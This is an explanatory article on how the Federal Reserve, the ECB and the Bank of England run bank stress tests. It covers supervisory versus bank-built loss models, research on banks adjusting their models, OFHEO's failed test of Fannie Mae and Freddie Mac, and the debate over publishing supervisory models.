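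The Federal Reserve is more lenient with small portfolios. If a type of loan is too small a part of a bank's business to count as material, the bank may choose whether to send the data. If it doesn't, the Federal Reserve uses the median loss rate of the banks for which that type is material. At least eight banks in the 2026 results have exactly the same credit-card loss rate, 17.4%, which is presumably that median. A bank therefore has an incentive to send its card data if it knows its customers are safer than average, and to withhold the data if it knows they are riskier. This matters little for small portfolios, but under the same rule for its main business, a bank would have an incentive to withhold its worst data.

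Because the supervisor uses its own models, a bank cannot lower its projected losses by changing an assumption in its own loan model. The bank can still influence the projected losses through its ratings of private companies, its trading sensitivities and its choice of what to report, so all three need checking.

### Comparing the banks' answers with the Federal Reserve's

The banks and the Federal Reserve test against the same scenario, so a difference between their results cannot come from one side assuming a milder recession. In *The Impact of Post Stress Tests Capital on Bank Lending*, Federal Reserve economists Bassett and Berrospide (2018) compared the capital implied by the supervisor's models with the capital implied by each bank's own, and called the difference the capital gap. They were concerned that a demanding supervisory model might make banks lend less, but they found no sign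 that the additional capital unduly restricted loan growth.

That result concerns the drawbacks of using a supervisor's model and is little evidence of which estimate is better. If a bank projects smaller losses than the Federal Reserve does, it may be too optimistic, or it may know something about its customers that an industry-wide model leaves out. The German study could settle a similar question by checking which loans later defaulted. A stress test, however, describes a recession that will probably never happen in that form, so there are no actual losses to compare with either projection.

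If a bank's own stress-test result agreed with the Federal Reserve's, that would not prove much about the accuracy of either. A bank whose result is far better than the Federal Reserve's can expect awkward questions about its capital planning, so it has a reason to build models that imitate the Federal Reserve's. The banks' own tests are most useful for risks specific to one bank, which a common model is designed to leave out.

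### The stress capital buffer

The Federal Reserve converts the projection into a requirement with a simple sum:

Stress capital buffer = largest fall in the CET1 ratio + four quarters of planned dividends

with dividends measured as a percentage of RWA, and a minimum of 2.5%. Suppose a bank's CET1 ratio starts at 12.5% and falls to 9.9% at its lowest, and its dividends are worth 0.4% of RWA. Its buffer is 2.6% + 0.4% = 3.0%. On top of the general minimum of 4.5%, it needs a CET1 ratio of at least 7.5%, and more if it is one of the global banks that pay a surcharge. A bank that drops below that level faces limits on dividends, share buybacks and bonuses.

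The buffer depends on how far the ratio falls, so starting with more capital does not reduce it. A bank can lower the buffer by making safer loans, earning more or paying smaller dividends. The buffer includes dividends because a bank may keep paying them early in a recession, before it realises how bad the losses will be.

The 2.5% minimum puts a floor under the supervisor's figure, much as the output floor does under a bank's, and it would often bind. In 2026 the projected fall was less than 2.5 percentage points at 20 of the 32 banks. If every bank had planned dividends worth 0.4% of RWA, the minimum would have set the buffer at 19 banks. For such banks, neither the models nor any attempt to influence them would affect the requirement.

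### The 2026 results and the move to averaging

The 32 banks lost $708 billion in the 2026 scenario, including $203 billion on credit cards and $158 billion on business loans, and all stayed above the minimum ratios. Their combined CET1 ratio fell by 1.6 percentage points, less than the 1.8 points in 2025 and less than in any other test since 2020. Ten more banks took part than in 2025, so the two years' figures are not fully comparable.

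The mild 2026 results did not change any bank's buffer, because the Federal Reserve had voted in February 2026 to keep the existing buffers until 2027, when it expected to have models that took account of public comments. It ran the 2026 test largely with the old models. First Citizens therefore did not need a bigger buffer, even though its ratio fell by 4.5 points.

On 30 September 2026, the Federal Reserve voted 6–1 to change how it uses the results, according to Campbell (2026) in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*. For banks tested in consecutive years, it will average the falls in the two latest tests. It will also consult the public every year on scenarios and important model changes, a step banks had sued to obtain. Averaging begins in 2028 so that both results come from models that have been through consultation, according to Bao in *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*,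 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn.

Suppose the bank in the example has falls of 2.6, 2.6, 3.6 and 2.6 points in four successive tests, and its dividends stay at 0.4%.

| | Fall in the test | Buffer without averaging | Buffer with averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 2 | 2.6 | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| Year 3 | 3.6 | 4.0% | 3.5% |
| Year 4 | 2.6 | 3.0% | 3.5% |

Without averaging, the buffer rises by a full point and drops back a year later, while with averaging it rises by half a point and stays there for two years. In general, the buffer changes each year by half the difference between the newest result and the one from two years earlier. If the results vary randomly around a steady level, the typical change is half as large as before. This matches the Federal Reserve's estimate, reported by Bao, that the reforms will reduce the yearly volatility of requirements by about 50% without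 materially changing their overall level.

Averaging suits results whose year-to-year movement is mostly noise, such as the errors caused by the unusual trading positions of October 2024, which had little to do with how risky the banks were. It is less suitable when a bank really has become riskier, and it delays the requirement most when those risks are growing quickly. If the fall of 3.6 points came from a rapid expansion into risky loans, the bank would have only half of the extra capital it needed after the first test and would have to wait another year for the rest. Michael Barr, the one governor who voted against the reforms, warned that they would significantly weaken the test and make banks less resilient. Michelle Bowman, the vice chair for supervision, argued that greater transparency and detail would keep the test strong.

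## How European and British supervisors challenge banks' stress-test results

In the European Union, each bank calculates its own stress-test result and the supervisor then challenges it. All banks use the same scenario and rules, but each bank estimates its loan losses with its own models. British supervisors also collect estimates from banks and weigh them against their own. Both approaches use what a bank knows about its customers, but they also let it argue for a lower figure.

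### The scenario and the rules

The EBA coordinates the EU-wide test and writes the method. The European Systemic Risk Board, an EU body that monitors risks to the whole financial system, designs the recession scenario with the ECB. The 2025 test covered 64 banks that hold 75% of the EU's banking assets, according to the EBA (2025). The ECB supervises 51 of them and tested another 45 medium-sized banks on the same scenario with a slightly simpler method. The ECB's *2025 stress test of euro area banks* (2025) therefore covers 96 banks.

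In the 2025 scenario, geopolitical conflict and trade barriers push up energy prices and interest rates, and output falls by 6.2% over three years. Under the EBA's method, a bank must assume that its balance sheet stays unchanged, so it cannot plan to sell its worst loans. It must also assume that any loan that defaults is still in default when the test ends. Suppose 2% of a bank's loans default each year, and half of those borrowers would normally be paying again a year later. The bank would expect about 4% of its loans to be in default after three years, but it must report 6%. This rule is unrealistic, but it stops banks from improving their results with optimistic guesses about recoveries.

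Supervisors have also taken over most of the income projections. They have projected net fee and commission income centrally since 2023, and in 2025 they added net interest income for most instruments. PwC's *EBA publishes draft stress test methodology and templates for 2025* says that the ECB now forecasts interest margins and reference rates through its data portal, with exceptions such as positions under hedge accounting. PwC thought the change reasonable because the formulas had become so prescriptive that banks had little to decide.

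Income affects the results nearly as much as loan losses do. In the 2025 stress test's recession scenario, banks' revenue after running costs added 4.8 percentage points to their combined CET1 ratio, while loan losses subtracted 5.0. A bank that could choose its own interest margin projections could offset a good part of its loan losses without changing its credit models. Banks still use their own models for losses on loans, trading and operational failures.

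### From the first submission to the final figure

In 2018 the ECB introduced a questionnaire about banks' credit models, which each bank submits with its figures. The ECB then compares each bank's projections with those of other banks and with the results of its own models, known as challenger models.

The ECB's benchmark for company loans is deliberately cautious. Its model produces a range of possible default probabilities for each industry, and the ECB uses the 75th percentile, which the actual probability should exceed only one time in four. Using the 95th percentile for industries exposed to tariffs would have lowered the combined CET1 ratio by about another 0.2 percentage points.

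Suppose a bank expects to lose 2% of its company loans, while the ECB's model gives 3% and similar banks expect 2.8%. The ECB asks for an explanation. The bank may be able to keep its figure if it shows, for example, that it has unusually good collateral, but it has to raise the figure if it has no convincing answer. In 2025, the ECB also took a tougher approach to submissions that were not cautious enough. As part of this, its staff visited selected banks during the test and planned longer inspections for afterwards.

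According to the ECB, banks initially projected that their combined CET1 ratio would fall by 3.08 percentage points in the recession scenario. By the end of the review, the projected fall was 3.96 points, more than a quarter larger. Loan losses of €455 billion lowered the ratio by 5.0 points, so at that rate the extra 0.88 points are worth roughly €80 billion of capital.

That figure shows that the challenge has a large effect, but it is a poor measure of how optimistic the banks were. It is a net figure, so some banks' results may have improved. Part of it may come from conservative ECB benchmarks or simple data errors. Banks also expect the challenge, so some may start with a low figure to leave room for concessions, while others may submit a cautious one to avoid questions.

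After the challenge, the banks' losses came to €628 billion and their combined CET1 ratio fell from 16.0% to 12.0% over the three years. Four banks would have missed their binding requirements, by a total of €4.0 billion. The test has no pass mark. According to the ECB's *Stress test shows that euro area banking sector is resilient* (2025), the result feeds into Pillar 2 guidance, a recommendation on how much capital a bank should have above its binding requirements. The ECB puts each bank in a bucket according to its largest fall in capital. Supervisors then set the bank's guidance within the bucket's range, or occasionally outside it.

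The output floor makes the fall in the ratio look smaller. With the Basel III rules fully in force, including the 72.5% floor, the same recession would lower the combined ratio by 3.29 points instead of 3.96. The floor raises some banks' RWA without reducing their losses, so the same loss is a smaller percentage of RWA. For example, a loss of €4 billion is 4% of €100 billion in RWA, but 3.2% of €125 billion.

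In the next test, in 2027, banks will still project most losses under the EBA's constraints, and supervisors will still project interest and fee income, according to the EBA. Regulation Tomorrow's *EBA issues draft methodology and templates for 2027 EU-wide stress test* (2026) puts the sample at 63 banks, 47 of them from the euro area. The draft method also includes climate risk for the first time. XBRL International's *EBA consults early on a simplified, climate-aware stress test* (2026) reports that the draft requires 55% fewer data points, mostly by reusing banks' regular reports.

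### Models that changed between tests

A bank that runs its own stress-test model can change it before the next test. Niepmann and Stebunovs (2018), in *Modeling Your Stress Away*, looked for such changes between the EU-wide tests of 2014 and 2016. Both were economists at the Federal Reserve, which uses its own models to test banks.

They could not see the banks' models, but they could reconstruct them approximately, because the EBA publishes the loss rates that each bank projects for each country, type of loan and year. For 50 banks that took part in both tests, they fitted an equation of the form

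ln(L / (1 − L)) = a + b × F

where L is the share of its loans in a country that a bank expects to lose in a year. F measures how bad the scenario is for borrowers in that country, based on economic growth, unemployment and inflation. The bank's usual level of losses is a, and b is its sensitivity to the economy. Fitting the equation separately to each test gave them a "2014 model" and a "2016 model" for every bank.

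They could then apply one year's models to the other year's test. If the scenario and the loans stay the same, any difference in losses must come from the models. The table shows the banks' combined loan losses in the adverse scenario.

| | 2014 scenario and loans | 2016 scenario and loans |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 models | €254bn | €237bn |
| 2016 models | €387bn | €179bn |

In both the 2014 and 2016 tests, the banks' models for that year projected lower losses than the other year's models would have. If the banks had kept their 2014 models, their projected losses in the 2016 test would have been about a third higher. *How EU banks modelled their stress away* (2018), the authors' later summary, puts the difference at around 28%.

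These totals probably exaggerate the effect. A model fitted to one scenario is less reliable when applied to another, and the errors do not cancel out. If two banks each lose €10 billion, and the equation doubles one loss and halves the other, the total rises by €5 billion. Some of the gap between the rows could therefore appear even if no bank had adjusted its model to suit the test.

The comparison between banks is stronger evidence. Model changes reduced losses most at the banks whose losses would have risen most under the new scenario. If the scenario alone would have raised one bank's losses by 10% and left another's unchanged, model changes typically cut the first bank's losses by about 13% more. A bank may have good reason to change its model if its borrowers have become safer, but the pattern remained after Niepmann and Stebunovs allowed for changes in average risk weights.

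This comparison could also mislead because it uses the same estimate, of what a bank's 2014 model would have produced in the 2016 scenario, to measure both the effect of the scenario and the effect of the model change. If that estimate is too high, the scenario looks harsher and the model change looks more generous, so errors in the estimate alone could produce the pattern. But measuring the model changes on the 2014 scenario, which doesn't require this estimate, gave very similar results. The reductions were also larger in countries that made up more of a bank's lending, where they would help its overall result most.

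Excluding the part explained by changes in risk, the model changes reduced the average bank's projected losses by an amount equal to 1.7% of its CET1 capital. For the ten banks that gained most, the reduction averaged 15% of CET1 capital. At a bank with a CET1 ratio of 14%, a reduction of that size is worth about two percentage points of the ratio.

In the two days after the 2016 results came out, share prices rose more at banks whose model changes had produced larger reductions in projected losses. The cost of insuring those banks' debt against default also tended to rise, although this result is statistically weak. If safer loans had explained the lower losses, that insurance should have become cheaper. The authors conclude that investors expected lower capital requirements, which are good for shareholders but bad for the banks' creditors.

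Supervisors had already challenged the published figures, so their challenge did not prevent the pattern and may have contributed to it. If supervisors questioned figures that had moved a long way since the last test and accepted the rest, they would have smoothed the results in this way. Niepmann and Stebunovs acknowledge that they cannot separate the banks' own changes from those negotiated with supervisors. They also found that the 2016 models predicted actual losses about as well as the 2014 ones. The models improved most at banks with little spare capital, perhaps because supervisors watched those banks more closely.

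The ECB has since tightened its review through the questionnaires and visits. But taking over the income projections does not address this finding, because the study concerns loan losses, which banks still project with their own models.

### The Bank of England's two sets of estimates

The Bank of England reaches its judgement using both the banks' projections and its own. Its staff review each bank's methods, documentation and use of judgement, and run their own models to compare banks on a consistent basis. The banks' projections give a closer view of each business, and preparing them is meant to improve how banks manage risk. A discrepancy between the two sets of projections can also reveal a fault in the Bank of England's own model.

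The Bank of England's full stress test takes 11 months. Some banks complained that doing it every year crowded out other risk management, and since 2025 the Bank has planned a full test only every other year. In the years between, it can run a desk-based exercise that relies mainly on the Bank's own estimates, as it did in 2024.

Seven banking groups, which account for 75% of British bank lending, took part in the Bank of England's 2025 stress test. Credit Strategy's *Bank of England launches latest bank capital stress test* describes a scenario in which the British economy shrinks by 5%, unemployment peaks at 8.5%, house prices fall by 28% and the Bank of England's interest rate reaches 8%. In this scenario, the banks' combined CET1 ratio fell from 14.5% to a low of 11.0% in the first year, and the Bank of England did not require any of them to strengthen its capital.

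When the Bank of England announced that it would test banks less often, it had not asked any participating bank for a plan to raise capital since 2016. It gave higher capital levels as one reason for the change. That is reasonable if the banks have become safer, but a test that had become too easy would produce the same good results. The Bank still uses the results to help set each bank's buffer, but it also considers other evidence and does not use a fixed formula.

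### Challenge or replacement

The table compares the three approaches, using each authority's latest full test.

| | Federal Reserve | ECB | Bank of England |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banks tested | 32 in 2026 | 96 in 2025 | 7 in 2025 |
| Loan losses | Supervisor's models | Banks' models, then challenge | Both sets of estimates |
| Interest and fee income | Supervisor's models | Mostly a common supervisory method | Both sets of estimates |
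| Effect on capital | Buffer set by formula | Guidance set within a range | One input to a judgement |

Challenging banks' figures is probably not much cheaper for the supervisor than replacing them with its own. The supervisor needs its own model either way, because without one it can only compare banks with each other and would miss an error they all share. It also needs people who can argue with each bank's specialists, so the work grows with the number of banks. Adding a bank to an industry-wide model takes little work beyond checking that bank's data.

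According to *Banking's Final Exam*, a book on stress testing, the bodies that coordinated the EU's early tests, from 2009 to 2011, had few staff and limited authority to question the figures that banks submitted.

Challenge clearly takes more of banks' money and staff time than replacement does, because banks have to build the models, run them and defend the results. *Back-testing European stress tests* (2017) notes that the exercise ties up large human and financial resources at both banks and authorities. Replacement also takes some of banks' resources, since they still have to supply detailed data.

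The main argument for using banks' own models is that they can include details that a model built for all banks leaves out, but the ECB's questionnaires suggest that many don't. About 40% of banks' probability-of-default models for company loans, and half of those for households, work on a whole portfolio at once, whereas the Federal Reserve projects losses on each company loan separately. About half of the banks in the 2025 test had no models for particular industries, even though the scenario hit some industries much harder than others. Banks do better on loss given default, where nearly two-thirds of their models for company loans work loan by loan and where local knowledge of collateral and courts should help most.

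An estimate is more independent if the supervisor replaces the bank's figure with its own than if it only challenges the bank's figure. A challenge starts from the bank's figure, and a supervisor with limited time will question the figures furthest from its benchmark, so a bank that stays slightly below the benchmark may never have to explain its figure. The EBA also lets banks use the ECB's benchmarks in place of their own models, so a bank can choose whichever gives the lower losses, unless the ECB asks why it switched.

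Negotiation can correct real mistakes, and American banks also argue with their supervisor. The model changes that followed Morgan Stanley's request for a review applied to every bank in the American test, whereas a European bank can negotiate a lower loss estimate for itself alone. Its competitors have little reason to contest the lower estimate because it does not change their own results.

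## Whether supervisory models are accurate, and whether to publish them

A supervisor's loss projection is independent of the bank but can still be wrong, and its errors are hard to find because the recession in the scenario almost never happens.

Even a real recession may not show whether a supervisory model is accurate. In April 2020 American unemployment rose to nearly 15%, above the 10% peak in that year's stress-test scenario. But government payments to households and relief for borrowers kept loan losses far lower than such a recession would normally cause. A model that projected heavy losses might have been right about a recession without that help.

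Kupiec, in *A regulatory stress test to-do list*, argues that little is known about the accuracy of supervisory models, partly because regulators keep the details confidential and nobody else can check them. How much outsiders can learn about the models' accuracy therefore depends partly on whether regulators publish them.

### What backtests can show

Philippon, Pessarossi and Camara partly got around the problem in their backtest of the European stress tests, using a method that Niepmann and Stebunovs later borrowed. They used the losses each bank projected in the official scenarios to estimate how sensitive its losses were to the economy. They then applied those estimates to what the economy actually did and compared the predicted losses with those the banks later reported.

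Across the EU, the method predicted actual losses well and showed no general bias. There was some evidence that banks underestimated their losses in countries with weak banking systems, where a bad result would have been most awkward. The overall finding is encouraging, but a model that predicts losses well in ordinary years can still fail in a crash.

A test can also project losses accurately and still require too little capital. *Testing Macroprudential Stress Tests* compares official projections with estimates based on market data. Both were closely related to the losses that followed in real downturns, but the official tests required too little capital. The study attributes this to regulatory risk weights. Suppose a bank has €100 billion of assets, €30 billion of risk-weighted assets (RWA) and €4 billion of capital, and loses €2 billion in the scenario. Its remaining capital is 6.7% of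 RWA, which looks comfortable, but only about 2% of its total assets.

Dexia is the best-known example of a bank that passed a stress test and then failed. The EU test of July 2011 put its capital ratio after a hypothetical recession at 10.4%, about twice the pass mark. By October, Belgium, France and Luxembourg were rescuing it. The test applied falls in market prices only to bonds that banks intended to trade, and Dexia intended to keep most of its government bonds. The test also left out the possibility that lenders would refuse to renew short-term loans, as Dexia's lenders did that autumn. A better model of loan losses would not have fixed either omission.

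### The American bank failures of 2023

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), Signature Bank and First Republic each had more than $100 billion of assets when they failed in the spring of 2023. None had taken the Federal Reserve's stress test. SVB had grown so quickly that its first test was not due until 2024, and the test did not cover the other two because they had no parent holding company.

SVB might well have passed a stress test anyway. It had put much of its depositors' money into long-term bonds, whose prices fell when interest rates rose in 2022. The capital rules let it leave most of the unrealised loss out of its capital ratio. In the Federal Reserve's 2022 and 2023 scenarios, interest rates fell, as they do in most recessions, and lower rates would have raised the value of those bonds. On 9 March 2023 depositors withdrew $42 billion, and regulators closed the bank the next day.

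In 2023 the Federal Reserve tested a second market shock, with higher inflation and interest rates, but it applied the shock only to the biggest banks' trading positions and did not use the results to set their capital requirements. No single scenario can have interest rates both rising and falling, so SVB's failure is a better argument for using several scenarios than for improving the model.

A study of the early American tests supports the same conclusion. In *Are the Federal Reserve's Stress Test Results Predictable?*, Glasserman and Tangirala found that banks' projected losses in 2013 were almost perfectly correlated with those in 2014. They argued that predictable results contain less information and that more varied scenarios would reveal more.

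Banks complain of the opposite, that results swing too much from year to year. Both can be true, because if three banks lose $2 billion, $3 billion and $5 billion in one test and $3 billion, $4.5 billion and $7.5 billion in the next, their losses are perfectly correlated between tests even though each bank's losses have risen by 50%. The capital buffer also depends on revenue and trading results, which can move separately from loan losses.

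### Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

One American regulator, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO), published its entire stress-test model years before the Federal Reserve began its own tests. OFHEO regulated Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, companies that Congress created to support home lending. They buy mortgages from lenders or guarantee them against default, and by June 2008 they held or guaranteed about $5.2 trillion of mortgages. A 1992 law created OFHEO and told it to base part of the companies' capital requirement on a stress test. Frame, Gerardi and Willen (2015), in *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*, reconstructed the test to find out why it missed the companies' later losses.

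The law fixed much of the scenario. OFHEO had to find the worst mortgage losses in a group of neighbouring states with at least 5% of the American population. It chose loans made in Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi and Oklahoma in 1983 and 1984. House prices in the test moved as they had in that part of the country from 1984 to 1993, and interest rates either rose or fell sharply. Each company needed enough capital to survive ten years of these conditions, plus 30% of that amount for management and operational risk. It also had to meet a simple minimum of 2.5% of its assets plus 0.45% of the mortgages it guaranteed but did not own.

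OFHEO took almost a decade to finish the rule, which applied from the third quarter of 2002. Admirers called it "state of the art". In a paper published in a Fannie Mae series, Joseph Stiglitz and two co-authors concluded that if the companies met the standard, their risk of insolvency was "effectively zero".

Both companies reported more capital than the test required in each of the 24 quarters when it applied. On 6 September 2008 the government judged them insolvent and took control. The Treasury eventually provided $187.5 billion, about 3.6% of the mortgages they had held or guaranteed.

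To separate faults in the model from faults in the scenario, Frame and colleagues ran the model with the actual path of house prices and interest rates. The two-year default rate on the companies' 30-year fixed-rate mortgages was about 2.0% at the end of 2007 and 2.5% in 2008, but the model still predicted around 0.5% in both years.

OFHEO estimated the model from mortgages made between 1979 and 1997 and never re-estimated it. Until 2006 the model's errors were fairly small, so a backtest in those years would have been reassuring. But the relationship between borrowing and default was changing. In data from before 2000, a mortgage for more than 90% of a house's value was about four times as likely to default as one for less than 60%, and by the end of 2008 it was 16 times as likely.

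Re-estimating the same equations every quarter on the latest seven years of data cut forecast errors after 2006 by about half. When Frame and colleagues then added more data about borrowers and places, local unemployment and county house prices improved the forecasts most, while credit scores and missing income documents made little difference.

The table shows how much capital OFHEO's test would have required for these mortgages with each version of the model. The last two columns show when the requirement would first have exceeded the 0.45% minimum, under OFHEO's house-price scenario and under the actual fall in prices that began in 2007.

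| Model | Capital required when the companies failed | Above 0.45%, OFHEO's scenario | Above 0.45%, actual fall in prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| OFHEO's original | 0.51% | Third quarter of 2008 | Fourth quarter of 2007 |
| Re-estimated every quarter | 1.70% | Fourth quarter of 2007 | Around the start of 2007 |
| Re-estimated, with added variables | 3.70% | Late 2007 | By the third quarter of 2006 |

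Under the original model, required capital first exceeded the minimum in the quarter the companies failed. With updated estimates, more variables and a realistic fall in house prices, the test would have given two years' warning.

House prices fell by 11% in OFHEO's scenario and by almost 18% in reality. Frame and colleagues do not fault the test for this, because a scenario severe enough to make failure impossible might cost more than it was worth. They are more critical of the timing, because OFHEO had prices rise by 2% over the first ten quarters, although new mortgages are most likely to default in their first few years.

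Another fault was that the test covered only mortgages the companies already had. More than half of the mortgages that defaulted in 2008 dated from 2006 and 2007, so tests run before 2006 could not have included them. Congress's auditors had advised OFHEO to leave out future loans because any assumption about them would be speculative. The Federal Reserve's test handles this better because it generally assumes that banks maintain their assets, but its models can't predict whether next year's loans will be worse than this year's.

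### Was publication to blame?

The 1992 law required OFHEO to consult the public on its test and describe it precisely enough for anyone with the data to apply it. OFHEO's acting director, Mark Kinsey, told Congress in 1999 that the model "can't be a black box". OFHEO therefore published every equation and parameter, and a material change would have required another formal rule-making.

Frame and colleagues think this discouraged OFHEO from improving the model and turned the test into a compliance exercise. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac also had less reason to invest in their own risk management and could take risks the model captured poorly.

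This is plausible, but the study cannot test it. The procedure did not prevent every change, since OFHEO made technical amendments to the rule in December 2006. OFHEO was also a weak regulator, and might have left a secret model unchanged too. It needed money from Congress each year, and the two companies spent $172.4 million on lobbying between 1998 and 2007. After OFHEO investigated Fannie Mae's accounts, its initial 2005 budget made the money conditional on replacing its director.

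Stale estimates and a mild scenario delayed the warning by a similar amount. Correcting either one would have raised the original requirement above the minimum in the fourth quarter of 2007, three quarters before the rescue. But OFHEO could have re-estimated the model with existing data, whereas few people foresaw how far house prices would fall. The failure to update the model is therefore the more serious fault, and publication matters mainly because it may have contributed to that failure.

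Publication also helped outsiders less than it should have, because Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac did not release data on individual loans. Anyone could read the equations, but few people could compare the forecasts with what borrowers did. Frame and colleagues had to use a commercial dataset, but without the published equations they could not have shown that defaults in the crisis were four to five times the forecast.

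### The case for secrecy

A bank that knows the supervisor's model can look for loans whose losses the model underestimates. Suppose the model projects losses of 6% on two kinds of loan, but the bank estimates from its own records that it would lose 4% on one and 9% on the other. If the bank moves $10 billion from the safer kind to the riskier, its likely losses rise by $500 million, but its stress-test result doesn't change. Daniel Tarullo gave this reason in 2016 for keeping the Federal Reserve's models secret.

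*Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (Leitner and Williams, 2020) sets out the trade-off formally. In its theory, a bank chooses between a safe asset and a risky one, and knows what the risky asset would be worth in a crisis. The supervisor has only an imperfect estimate of that value from its model. If the estimate is too low, the bank fails the test, has to switch to the safe asset and bears a cost, such as a fall in its share price.

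Suppose the safe asset pays $100 million. The risky one costs the same and pays $200 million in normal times, but only W in a crisis, which has a probability of 20%. The bank's expected gain from choosing the risky asset, in millions of dollars, is

0.8 × 200 + 0.2 × W − 100 = 60 + 0.2 × W

which is always positive. If a crisis also causes $350 million of damage to the rest of the economy, the expected damage is $70 million. Society then gains from the risky investment only if W is at least $50 million.

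If W is $10 million but the supervisor's model estimates it to be much higher, a bank that can see the model will invest. It expects to gain $62 million, while society as a whole loses $8 million. If the model is secret, the bank has to guess whether it would pass. With a 20% chance of passing and a $200 million cost for failing, it would expect to lose $148 million by investing, so it chooses the safe asset.

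Secrecy can also deter good investments. If W is $60 million, society gains $2 million from the risky asset. But a bank that gives itself a 60% chance of passing expects to lose $37 million, so it doesn't invest. The supervisor could make the test easier. If that raises the chance of passing to 85%, the bank expects to gain $31 million and invests. Its chance of passing with the bad asset might also rise, say from 20% to 40%, but it would still expect to lose $95 million on that asset.

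For this reason, Leitner and Williams find that secrecy is always better than full disclosure if the supervisor can adjust the pass mark freely. Full disclosure can be better when very different banks all face the same pass mark, because a test easy enough to reassure a cautious bank may let a reckless one take too much risk. In other cases it is best to reveal only partial information, such as whether the model's estimate for an asset is above a certain level. The published version, Leitner and Williams (2023), gives banks with a strong appetite for risk as an example.

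The Federal Reserve applies the same minimum to card lenders, brokers and global banks, which on this reasoning favours disclosure. However, the theory is about a test that banks pass or fail, whereas a poor result now usually means a larger capital buffer. If that makes an unexpected result less harmful to a bank, secrecy should deter fewer good investments. The theory also takes the accuracy of the supervisor's model as given, so it leaves out any improvement that public criticism might bring.

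Publication could also push banks towards the same assets. From 2019 the Federal Reserve published some equations and the projected losses on hypothetical loan portfolios. Leitner and Williams warned in an article about their research that even these hypothetical portfolios could become benchmarks, because banks can be more certain how the supervisor will treat similar loans. If many banks make the same kinds of loans, an error in the model affects all of them.

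Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr, who has opposed the reforms, expects full publication to make this worse. In his *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (Barr, 2025), he predicted that banks would also make temporary changes to their balance sheets and buy hedges they could not maintain in a real crisis. He feared a "model monoculture", in which banks study the Federal Reserve's models and neglect their own, so nobody notices a risk the official models miss.

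Secrecy gives only limited protection against gaming, however. The Federal Reserve publishes each bank's results, and a bank can learn a good deal about the models by comparing several years of results with its own loans. The near-perfect correlation that Glasserman and Tangirala found suggests that banks could already predict much of their loan-loss result. Publishing the models in full makes gaming easier and more precise, but banks could do some of it without publication.

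### The case for disclosure

The stress test sets a legal requirement for each bank, and supporters of disclosure think a bank should be able to see how the Federal Reserve calculated that requirement. Michelle Bowman, the vice chair for supervision, made this argument in her *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (Bowman, 2025). She objected that the test had always lacked transparency, swung unreasonably from year to year and offered no meaningful appeals process. A bank can hardly argue that a model's results are wrong without knowing how the model works, although publishing the model does not provide an appeal.

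Secret models also make it hard for banks to plan. A bank thinking of expanding its card business needs to know how much capital the new loans will require, but it finds out only after it has made them. In *Proposals to enhance the transparency and public accountability*, a memo from the Federal Reserve's staff to its governors, Aiken, Williams and colleagues (2025) argue that better planning could help banks lend more. Leitner and Williams cite a related study suggesting that uncertainty about new mortgage rules led banks to cut mortgage lending.

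The strongest argument for publishing the models is that outsiders may find mistakes in them. Stephen Miran, another governor, made this argument in his *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (Miran, 2025), where he complained that the test had been obscure since it began and had not faced the rigorous scrutiny that public comment would bring. The American mortgage case supports him, since independent economists found serious errors once they had both the equations and suitable data.

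But banks are best placed to criticise the Federal Reserve's models, because they have detailed records of their own loans, while the loan-level data that large banks report for the stress test are confidential. Banks also have little reason to report an error that lowers their requirement. Barr calls the likely result a "one-way ratchet". If banks contest every assumption that is too harsh and ignore those that are too mild, the test will become weaker even if the supervisor accepts only well-founded comments.

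Academics and investors could correct that bias, but they need data as well as equations. The Federal Reserve could help by regularly publishing comparisons of its models' forecasts with actual losses. It could run the models on the actual path of the economy, as Frame and colleagues did, and report both overestimates and underestimates.

### From the lawsuit to the final rule

The Federal Reserve promised on 23 December 2024 to publish its models and seek comments on them. According to Bowman, it did so to avoid a lawsuit over the legality of the stress test. Banks and business groups announced such a lawsuit the next day. Bowman later criticised the Federal Reserve for waiting until litigation was inevitable before dealing with complaints it had known about for years.

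In September 2025 Barr proposed a different solution. Bloomberg Law's *Fed's Barr Offers Alternative Reforms to Big-Bank Stress Test* (2025) reported that he wanted to separate capital requirements from the test results and tailor them more closely to each bank. The test could then remain unpredictable without causing sudden changes in requirements. The Bank Policy Institute, one of the groups that had sued, told Banking Dive that the plan would abandon the move towards transparency and was inconsistent with the law. The plan would also have made requirements depend less on a formula and more on supervisors' judgement, which banks would find even harder to predict or challenge.

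The Federal Reserve published its models in October 2025, including their equations, variables and coefficients. It also explained the models' limitations and the alternatives staff had considered. ABA Banking Journal (2025) reported that the groups behind the lawsuit welcomed the chance for anyone to review the models.

Under the accompanying proposal, the Federal Reserve would publish each year's scenario around 15 October, take comments for at least 30 days and settle the final version by 15 February. It would also start the test from banks' positions on 30 September instead of 31 December. The earlier date is a useful safeguard because a bank could not rearrange its loans after seeing the scenario. A bank could still adjust its lending over several years to suit the models, which change more slowly than the scenarios.

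The Federal Reserve also proposed to consult on any material change to a model before using it. A change would count as material if it could move any bank's capital ratio after the stress by at least 0.2 percentage points, or move banks' ratios by an average of at least 0.1 points, counting rises and falls alike. For example, a new model that raised one bank's ratio by 0.15 points and lowered another's by the same amount would count as material.

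A model change here means a new model or a conceptual change to an existing one, so re-estimating the same equations with newer data would not seem to require consultation. This matters because OFHEO's worst mistake was failing to re-estimate. Adding a variable, such as county house prices in the mortgage case, would probably count as a conceptual change and could take an extra year. The staff memo acknowledged that such delays might let risks build up where the test was too lenient.

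Barr thought the models published in October 2025 were already weaker. He calculated that the new models for credit, market and operational risk would have raised projected capital ratios in the 2024 or 2025 test by about one percentage point, or roughly $115 billion of capital. The staff expected the whole package to leave requirements about the same, largely because a new revenue model would offset the difference. Barr doubted the offset would last, because the revenue model would rely partly on the industry's own estimates of income and expenses, and banks would have a reason to make those estimates more optimistic.

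In February 2026, Barr dissented from the freeze on capital buffers, an example of the delay he had been concerned about. In his *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test* (Barr, 2026), he argued that consultation was already making the test stagnate, because banks' requirements no longer reflected their latest risks. One year's delay during a change of system is weak evidence of permanent stagnation, although OFHEO's model was also only slightly out of date at first.

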